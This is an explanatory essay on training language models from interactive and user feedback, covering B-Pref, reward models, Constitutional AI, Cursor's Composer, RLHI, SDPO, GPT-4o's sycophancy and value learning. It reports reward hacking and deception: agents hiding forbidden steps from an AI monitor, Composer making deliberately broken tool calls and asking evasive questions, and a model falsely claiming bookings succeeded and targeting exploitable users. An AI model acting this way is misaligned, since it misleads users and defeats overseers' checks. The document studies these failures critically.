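A single experiment with human participants is affordable. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) describes a study with 153 online workers who spent about 14 minutes each, or about 36 hours in all. The study found that asking people for feedback made them trust the system less and think it less accurate, which testing on a stored dataset could not have shown.

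However, researchers usually try more than one version of an algorithm. A team that wanted to test 50 versions with 63 teachers each would need 3,150 people. With a fixed dataset, it would need only computers, and it could rerun every test after finding a bug. I think this is the strongest practical reason researchers prefer fixed data, because it affects even those who are convinced that interaction is useful.

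### Simulated teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark that replaces the people with software. Testing many algorithms with real people would take too long, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check what the learner has learned. In B-Pref, a simulated teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot whose reward at every moment the researchers know. It prefers clip A to clip B with probability

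P(A) = σ( β × (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>) ), where *R* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*H*−*t*</sup> *r<sub>t</sub>*

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* of a clip with *H* steps, and σ is the logistic function again. β determines how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. A perfect teacher has an infinitely large β and a γ of 1. Earlier studies often used only this perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues added five flawed ones:

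| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Sometimes prefers the worse clip, more often when the two are close (β = 1) |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to the earlier part of each clip (γ = 0.9) |
| Careless | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |

For example, suppose one robot earns 3 points in the first of 11 steps and then nothing, while another earns 2 points in the last step. The perfect teacher prefers the first robot. By the last step, the short-sighted teacher counts the 3 points as only 3 × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.05, so it prefers the second.

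The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested performed fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often poorly with the noisy and careless ones. A benchmark with only perfect teachers would not have revealed this weakness.

Even the flawed teachers are much simpler than people. Lee and colleagues tested one flaw at a time, though their software can combine them. The teachers' standards don't rise as the learner improves, unlike those of the people in the virtual dog experiment. The teachers also can't choose what to test, explain an objection or change their minds about the task. The benchmark requires tasks with a known reward, which a developer could use to train the robot without a teacher. It therefore can't include tasks whose reward nobody can write down, which are the ones that most need people.

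### Who studies the interface

How much a teacher can convey depends on her software, and most people who study such software work in human-computer interaction, a separate field from machine learning. Shi (2026) complains in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail.

For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, people ranked between four and nine answers to the same request instead of comparing two. Ranking *K* answers produces *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so ranking nine yields 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could provide. OpenAI's researchers had to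 keep the comparisons from one request together during training to reduce overfitting.

Shi describes six interfaces, all of which pass only preferences or rankings to the training algorithm. One of them, DxHF, breaks two answers into separate claims and links similar ones so that a person can compare the answers claim by claim. But a person who spots a false claim in an otherwise better answer has no way to mark it as false. Better interfaces would have limited benefit unless machine-learning researchers also built algorithms that could use the extra information. Shi helped build two of the six, so he has an interest in the subject, but the limit on what they pass on is plain from the designs.

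Research on AI coding agents shows a similar division. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that the field rewards agents for finishing harder tasks without human help. A benchmark typically records whether the finished code passes its tests, but not whether the agent understood the request, accepted corrections or produced code that a person could check. They also note a severe shortage of open data on conversations between programmers and coding agents. The companies that sell the agents presumably have plenty of this data, so the shortage affects university researchers more.

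### The success of large datasets

Researchers also favored fixed datasets because they produced good results. Sutton's argument about computation describes this pattern, and language models trained on very large amounts of text are its most successful recent example. A young researcher in 2020 had good reason to choose larger datasets over human teachers.

The success of fixed datasets is less relevant to human judgements, which are much scarcer than text. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hou and colleagues in which current RLHF techniques gained little from far more preference data. If more comparisons add little, the choice and order of comparisons become more worth studying. Several groups have looked for ways to get the benefits of interaction with fewer hours of human work.

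### Letting a reward model stand in for people

The Arbital essay proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the system while people continue to rate some answers. The reward model in RLHF is such an evaluator. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions in their 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games.

People still have to supply the comparisons, and supply new ones as the answers change. The reward model's mistakes also make reward hacking possible.

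Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reduce the number of comparisons further by updating everything as the answers arrive:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to each of 64 requests.
2. A hundred small networks, added to the reward model, each estimate the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another.
3. For each request, the algorithm selects the two answers on which these estimates vary most.
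4. The algorithm obtains the 64 choices, updates the reward model and then the language model, and starts again.

One request in the study was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but would learn something about the task from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral."

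With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices about the original model's answers. If the result held for people, it would change the cost example. Ten variants with 20,000 fresh judgements each would need 200,000 judgements in total, the same number as a shared file large enough for ordinary RLHF to perform as well. The shared file would need fewer judgements only if there were more than ten variants.

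However, a reward model made all the choices in place of people, and it also judged the final answers. It was based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from human feedback. Its choices followed the same Bradley–Terry formula as the learner's reward model, but people's choices may not follow that formula. The paper's much larger figure, a thousandfold saving at a million choices, is an extrapolation.

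Real people would also slow the method down. Twenty thousand choices make about 312 batches of 64, and if people took ten minutes to return each batch, the delays would add 52 hours to training. That is tolerable for one run, but a developer would have to keep people available at the right times, whereas a file of comparisons can be used whenever a computer is free.

### Judging answers by written principles

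Another way to reduce the number of human judgements needed is to write down the principles they should follow. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developers use these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

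In the original experiments, people still made the comparisons about helpfulness, and the AI made those about harmlessness. People also have to write the principles and check the results, but they no longer have to judge every new answer, so ten sets of 20,000 judgements take mainly computer time. If the developers change a principle, the AI can judge everything again.

Later methods go further in the same direction. OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains a model to reason about a written safety policy, and a second model that is given the policy scores its answers. Anthropic has used Claude to generate training data from its constitution and to rank possible answers.

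An AI judge's errors are harder to average out than people's. If nine people each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a pair of answers, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If an AI judge misreads a principle in one case out of five, asking it nine times about one of those cases will probably produce the same wrong answer each time. People share some misunderstandings too, but nine people are less alike than nine copies of one model.

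Romberg and colleagues cite Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that labels from language models led to incorrect statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. An AI judge can also hide real disagreement. Yeh and colleagues' annotators disagreed about what counts as a fault, and their different answers showed that the question was open. A single AI judge gives only one answer, so the data suggest more agreement than there is among people.

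### Simulating the user

A language model can also play a person who makes requests, answers questions and complains. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists interactive learning and reinforcement learning among the uses of such simulated users. Wang and colleagues want them for coding agents, which could practise asking for missing details or changing course halfway through a task.

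Simulated users are more flexible than the teachers in B-Pref, but they have no known reward function to check the learner against. People still have to decide which users to simulate, provide examples of real behaviour and test whether the simulation resembles it. If a simulated user's requests are clearer than those of real people, an agent trained with it may never learn to handle vague ones.

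*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of studies in which people evaluate explanations of a model's decisions, considered replacing these people with simulations unrealistic, partly because of people's cognitive biases. Simulations have since improved. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites evidence that they can imitate human behaviour believably, but says it is still an open question when they can replace people.

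For now, simulated users seem most useful for choosing which versions of an algorithm to test with real people. A team could test 50 versions on simulated users and then compare the best two with real people. At 63 teachers per version, that would take 126 people instead of 3,150. This method fails if the version that suits real people best does badly in simulation, so the team should occasionally test some of the rejected versions with people too.

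### Agents that correct a model's failures

The most ambitious replacement is an AI agent that takes over much of the supervisor's work. It examines how a model fails, decides what to teach it next, and tests the result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced such an agent in March 2026 and reported that it reduced failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with minimal human intervention.

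In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

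For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which a low score on any one test pulls down sharply. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be only 43%. If it made no progress on the third test, the geometric mean would be zero.

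The best methods reduced all ten failures on the tests the agents had worked on. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not generalise when the agents could optimise only one test.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let people revise their methods too, since learning from results is the advantage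 under discussion.

People still choose or build the tests, set the rules and decide whether the outcome is acceptable. Their mistakes matter more because the agents try hard to improve whatever the tests measure. The agents also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests or hid forbidden steps from the AI monitor that checked their code. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognize.

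In this form of interactive training, AI agents act as the supervisor. They work from test scores and retrain the model for each attempt, whereas a human supervisor might correct individual answers. This works for failures that people already know how to measure. If someone notices a problem that no test covers, they still have to describe it and build a test before the agents can help.

### Which obstacles remain in 2026

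The cost of fresh judgements is now a weak reason to avoid data from the learner's own behaviour when an AI judge or an automatic test can supply most of them. Cost is still a strong reason if the right judgement depends on what a particular person wants, or on expert knowledge that the AI judge lacks.

Comparing methods that rely on human teachers is still hard. Simulations reduce the number of slow experiments with people, but researchers need some of those experiments to check the simulations. The shortage of good tools seems to be more a matter of priorities. Software engineers can build better interfaces, and coding agents should make that easier, but someone has to consider the interfaces worth maintaining.

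Developers have meanwhile adopted the parts of interaction that fit into large-scale training. They collect comparisons in rounds, pay people to search for failures, and use AI judges and questioners between rounds. Robotics companies let operators take over when a robot gets into trouble, and the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its model on how users respond to suggestions. It is still rare for a single person to watch a large model learn, question it and choose its next lesson.

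## Can the people who use a system train it?

Every popular language model already has many users who read its answers and object to the bad ones. If developers could train on these reactions, they would get judgements of the current model in real situations without paying for them.

Users differ from supervisors because they are trying to get something done, not to teach the system. A supervisor picks cases that might expose a misunderstanding and checks whether her last correction worked. When a user gets a bad answer, she may fix it herself or give up, and the developer learns little from either. She also sees only her own case, so if a model invents a reference, she can't tell whether it did the same for many other users that day.

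*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% moved on to a new request. Another 27% tried again with a clarification or some feedback, 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of the Meta AI chatbot reacted with a heart to about 0.1% of its messages, often to end a conversation warmly. A developer who wants to learn from users therefore has to infer most of their opinions from what they do or write next.

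### Edits that users keep

Programmers leave clearer traces than most users, because they either keep a model's code or they don't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on live use:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the work of the current version.
2. It converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
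3. Training adjusts the model to earn more of them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and users' responses to it start the next cycle.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This keeps the data on-policy, or almost. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on older data would also be more likely to keep reinforcing a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Even at this speed, the process isn't interactive training, because a single user's reaction is a tiny part of billions of tokens and she can't see what it changed.

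Most of Composer's training still happens away from users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated sessions. Live use mainly adds a real programmer, who is much harder to simulate than a computer.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the margins of error. If these are relative changes and users kept 80 of every 100 edits before, they would now keep about 82.

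These are the company's own figures, and the improvement is modest. The first two measures are probably close to what the model was trained to improve. A programmer may also keep a bad edit because she hasn't yet noticed what is wrong with it.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned ways to score better without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so those examples produced neither reward nor penalty. Composer began to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

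Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of succeeding. An honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and a broken call scores 0. The model didn't need a plan to make broken calls, though Jackson and colleagues call them deliberate. Training kept making failed attempts less likely, and nothing made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the −0.4 average for an honest attempt.

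The other failure is more awkward for people who favor learners that ask questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify her request. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1, and a question scores 0. If the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit, editing scores −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better even when the request was clear and the answer won't help.

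The booking assistant in the section on active learning had a reason to stop asking questions, because each one counted against the assistant as well as its user. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, its incentive to ask never reversed, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

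A machine's question can therefore be evasive rather than a sign of uncertainty. Users could hardly have detected the problem, since an evasive question looks just like a helpful one. Detecting it required looking at the editing rate across many users.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. This argument is reasonable for code, which people run and test, but weaker when a bad answer pleases the person who receives it.

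### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Cursor reduces what users do to a score, but a written complaint often explains what was wrong. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a method called RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction) to use this information. One version works as follows:

1. A language model finds messages in which a user tries again and gives some feedback, such as a request for more statistics.
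2. The model rewrites its earlier answer in light of that message.
3. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer of a pair, and the original becomes the rejected one.
4. A reward model removes pairs in which the rewrite is worse than the original, and a further filter removes other poor examples.
5. The developers train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO, adding a short description of each user's tastes drawn from her past conversations.

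For requests without a follow-up, another version generates 64 answers, and a reward model scores them, taking the user's tastes into account. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and used OpenAI's o3 to compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training. After training on rewrites, it won 52.0%, or 54.9% if it also received a description of the user when answering. Including the description reduced the model's score for following instructions from 45.5% to 44.5%. In a study of ten people, participants preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

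More than two thirds of this gain didn't depend on the users' feedback. In a control experiment, the model wrote its new answers without seeing the feedback or its own earlier answer, and training on those still raised the win rate to 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of general requests, the feedback made almost no difference (35.2% with it and 34.7% without). As one would expect, the users' comments helped most with matching individual tastes.

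The filter mattered even more. Training on rewrites improved the overall win rate by 23.4 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 without it. Some of the feedback was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier request, so a reward model filtered the complaints used for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also found such feedback unreliable. Using the content of the feedback improved a model's answers to short questions written for a test, but not to longer and more complex ones.

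Variety helped too. Training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten. Users have this advantage over a single supervisor, who can give many lessons but draws only on her own needs and habits.

### Which words were wrong

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use the complaint without a rewrite or a reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calls the method SDPO, for "self-distillation policy optimization". It relies on the fact that a model often understands what it did wrong once it reads the user's reply. For each token of its original answer, SDPO compares the probability the model gave it at the time with the probability it would give if it had already seen that reply:

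A<sub>*i*</sub> = log( π(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*,*o*,*y*<sub><*i*</sub>) / π(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*,*y*<sub><*i*</sub>) )

- *x* is the conversation up to and including the request.
- *y<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token of the model's answer, and *y*<sub><*i*</sub> stands for the tokens before it.
- *o* is the user's next message.
- π is the probability that the model gives the token.

Training makes a token more likely if A<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and less likely if it is negative.

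In one example, a user asks whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that she asked for only yes or no. If "yes" had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.6 given the complaint, its value is log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, so training reinforces it slightly. If the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the comma's value is log(0.06/0.6), or −2.30, so training strongly discourages the model from continuing. TAMER's disapproval key would have penalised the correct "yes" along with the rest.

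If the user instead changes the subject, for instance by asking for 27 times 4 after the model has drafted an email, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. This is useful because many messages are new requests.

The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. For the main experiment they used a selection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, and for a comparison they drew conversations at random:

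| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B before | After, selected conversations | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard prompts, mainly maths and code (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
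| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every test when trained on selected conversations, but got worse at hard prompts when trained on random ones. The smaller model also got worse at hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's reply. That makes sense, because the model uses the reply to judge its own answer, and if it misunderstands a complaint, it learns the wrong lesson.

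Both this experiment and the main one for RLHI used stored conversations between users and a different model, so neither was a live loop. The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and SDPO trained on them unchanged. For RLHI, the researchers replaced them with new answers from Llama, so some of the users' complaints may be about faults that the new answers didn't have.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO in a live loop with simulated users. The model learned a user's preferred style, and after 50 exchanges its answers beat the original model's over 85% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the model adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the style, so the result shows how fast SDPO can adapt to a consistent user. Real people are less consistent and sometimes want things that are bad for them.

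### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

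The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's stored tests before its release, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not have shown whether those doubts were justified, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had gone into the reward.

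The account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his blog, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Meta's experiment with hearts isolates the effect better. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3:

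| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Scores for helpfulness and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Helpfulness slightly lower, safety lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Helpfulness lower still, safety about as low as at 0.1 |

Since users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The rise came from the model becoming more positive and bubbly. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, it repeatedly ended its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often used hearts to say goodbye. The prediction also tended to penalise justified refusals, which users rarely reward.

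### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might do to get users' approval. They trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated answers more likely.

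In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had worked. A real traveller might give this answer a thumbs-up and discover at the airport that she has no booking, after her rating had already influenced the model's training.

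In another scenario, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to do so within a few rounds, despite its earlier ordinary safety training. When the researchers had only 2% of the users reward encouragement, the model encouraged those users and gave the others sensible advice.

Such a small group can influence a model that can distinguish its members from other users. Suppose 100 users each give +1 for an answer they like and −1 for one they don't, and two of them like encouragement while the other 98 like sensible advice. Encouraging everyone scores 2 − 98 = −96, and advising everyone sensibly scores 98 − 2 = 96. A model that can tell the two groups apart can give each the answers it likes and score 100. The 98 can't prevent this, because their ratings only affect how the model treats people like them. According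 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time of the flattering update, and 2% of them would be 10 million people.

In most of the experiment, the users' descriptions contained hints about whether they were gullible or independent, but the result held without the hints. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Yet standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable.

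No real people took part, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, one of which they call unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that the number hardly matters if 2% is enough. This is partly right, but the model must meet such users often enough in training to learn from them, and their ratings must be fairly consistent.

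### Proposed remedies

Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training to reduce harmful behaviour, but it fell only a little, even when up to three quarters of the data came from safety datasets. The models scored better on the standard tests, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario it led the model to stop lying about bookings and instead talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic is harder for a filter to recognise than a lie and, like Composer's clarifying questions, let the model avoid a task it was likely to fail.

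Another approach is to give users' approval a minor role. Han and colleagues favour the smaller weight on hearts, which brought about a third of the extra hearts with little loss of helpfulness. Meta's developers were more cautious with the characters people chat with on Instagram and WhatsApp. They made trained annotators' preferences the main reward (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Some annotators held live conversations with a character and mildly challenged it to see whether it stayed in its role, which is much closer to supervision than pressing a heart. The developers used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

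Of the eight versions released after the public launch, all but version 12 increased engagement. The reward model had preferred version 12's answers over the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones, a sign that training had exploited the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better. The rule is based on a handful of releases. It also protects engagement, which Meta wanted to increase, but people can spend more time with a character without being better off.

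Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, rewards a mixture of behaviours so that no single one dominates. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning days later. In simulated conversations, rewarding agreement alone improved predicted return visits 95% as much as rewarding their preferred mixture of 26 signals. It also reduced users' signs of distress, but mainly because users wrote less about themselves. A developer who looked only at return visits and distress would have considered the flattering version a success.

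With the mixture, simulated users showed more positive feelings and no significant change in distress. In a test with real users, a model trained on it increased return visits and signs of therapeutic progress. This is the most encouraging result for training on user behaviour, though it comes from the company that sells the chatbot. The researchers couldn't measure changes in depression at this scale. In simulation, some of the trained models drifted from the mixture's aims, and their simulated users lost interest more often.

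OpenAI's remedies concern how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to experts who spend time with a model before launch. It also committed to holding back a model over its behaviour even when A/B test results are good. Its account includes no evidence yet that these steps work, but they address what went wrong in April 2025, when the only warning before the release came from people who had interacted with the model themselves.

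## Can interactive feedback convey human values?

The testers who thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off were right, but a system can't learn from a vague doubt what it should have done instead. Supporters of interactive training hope that people can teach a system more by questioning it, correcting it and explaining their judgments. Whether that would be enough to teach it human values depends on how much it would need to learn.

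Suppose an assistant program does the weekly shopping for Martin, a retired teacher with diabetes. His feedback would have to cover at least four things:

- Which outcomes are good. Martin wants to stay healthy, but he also loves cake.
- Which methods are acceptable. The assistant could keep him away from cake by claiming that the bakery had closed, and he would be furious if he found out.
- How to weigh conflicts. A slice at his granddaughter's birthday party may be worth a bad reading the next morning.
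- How to read the feedback itself. "Never buy cake again", typed an hour after a blood test, may not mean never.

Learning this much about Martin's shopping is *narrow value learning*, which concerns one person's wishes in one kind of task. *Ambitious value learning* aims to describe what people value well enough for a machine to act on that description in any situation, including new ones. A machine could learn to do Martin's shopping very well without learning how to share out a scarce vaccine.

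### How much an answer can convey

When Martin says which of two shopping lists he prefers, the assistant gets at most one bit of information. Twenty comparisons can therefore distinguish at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible sets of wishes. To get that far, every question has to split the remaining possibilities in half and every answer has to be right. If Martin picks the wrong list one time in five, a comparison is worth at most

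1 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 + 0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 ≈ 0.28 bits

Twenty comparisons then provide about 5.6 bits, enough to distinguish 47 possibilities, and reaching a million would take at least 72 comparisons.

A million possibilities is also fewer than it sounds, because 20 unrelated yes-or-no opinions can combine in that many ways. If Martin's opinions were all unrelated, 20 comparisons could record only 20 of them. Feedback conveys more than this because opinions are correlated. Someone who objects to a lie about the bakery will probably object to a lie about the pharmacy. A learner that has already learned these correlations, perhaps from the text it trained on, needs only a few answers to find out how Martin differs from other people.

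Large developers can collect plenty of information through feedback. The 200,000 choices in the ordinary RLHF run that Asghari and colleagues used for comparison could hold as much information as an uncompressed text file of about 4,000 words, though they actually hold less because many of them convey the same information.

A sentence can convey more information than a choice between options. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could in principle carry 133 bits. A real sentence carries much less, because most such strings are nonsense, but "I don't want anyone managing me" still rules out a whole class of methods at once. The assistant has to work out which methods that includes, such as whether a reminder about blood sugar counts as managing the speaker. If it interprets the sentence wrongly, the extra information doesn't help.

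### Goals and mistakes look alike

Martin can order cake or fruit, and he orders cake. Either he wants cake more than he wants a good blood test, or he wants the good blood test and gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. They describe a person by two parts. A reward function *R* scores what he wants, and a planner *p* turns it into behaviour, complete with his skills, habits and biases. The learner sees only the result, *p*(*R*), and many different pairs produce the same result:

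| Value of cake | Value of fruit | How Martin chooses | What he orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | He picks what he values most | Cake |
| 0 | 1 | He picks what he values least | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | He orders cake whatever he values | Cake |

Watching Martin for longer doesn't help the learner identify his values. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what he would do in every possible situation. It can still explain his behavior by giving a value of 1 to whatever he would do and 0 to everything else, or by reversing both the values and the way he chooses.

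Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce all of Martin's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that only describes this behaviour. Each row of the table can be written as that program plus a line or two, such as "score 1 if this is what he does, otherwise 0", so the absurd explanations are among the shortest.

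A sensible account of Martin would probably be longer, because it would also have to record how strongly each temptation affects him and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their result but call it a conjecture. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is short. But even if a learner found the sensible account, it could reverse both what Martin wants and how he acts on it. This would give an explanation of about the same length, in which he wants the opposite of everything and always picks what he wants least.

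In their poker example, Alice holds a full house, which beats almost anything her opponent Bob could have, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards, or fold and give up the hand. She calls, which could serve either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob's affection, has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand, and means to flatter him by letting him win.

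Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. An observer who watched her play when she knew Bob's hand could also make a good guess, but only by assuming she acts sensibly when she has the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and can't come from observation alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

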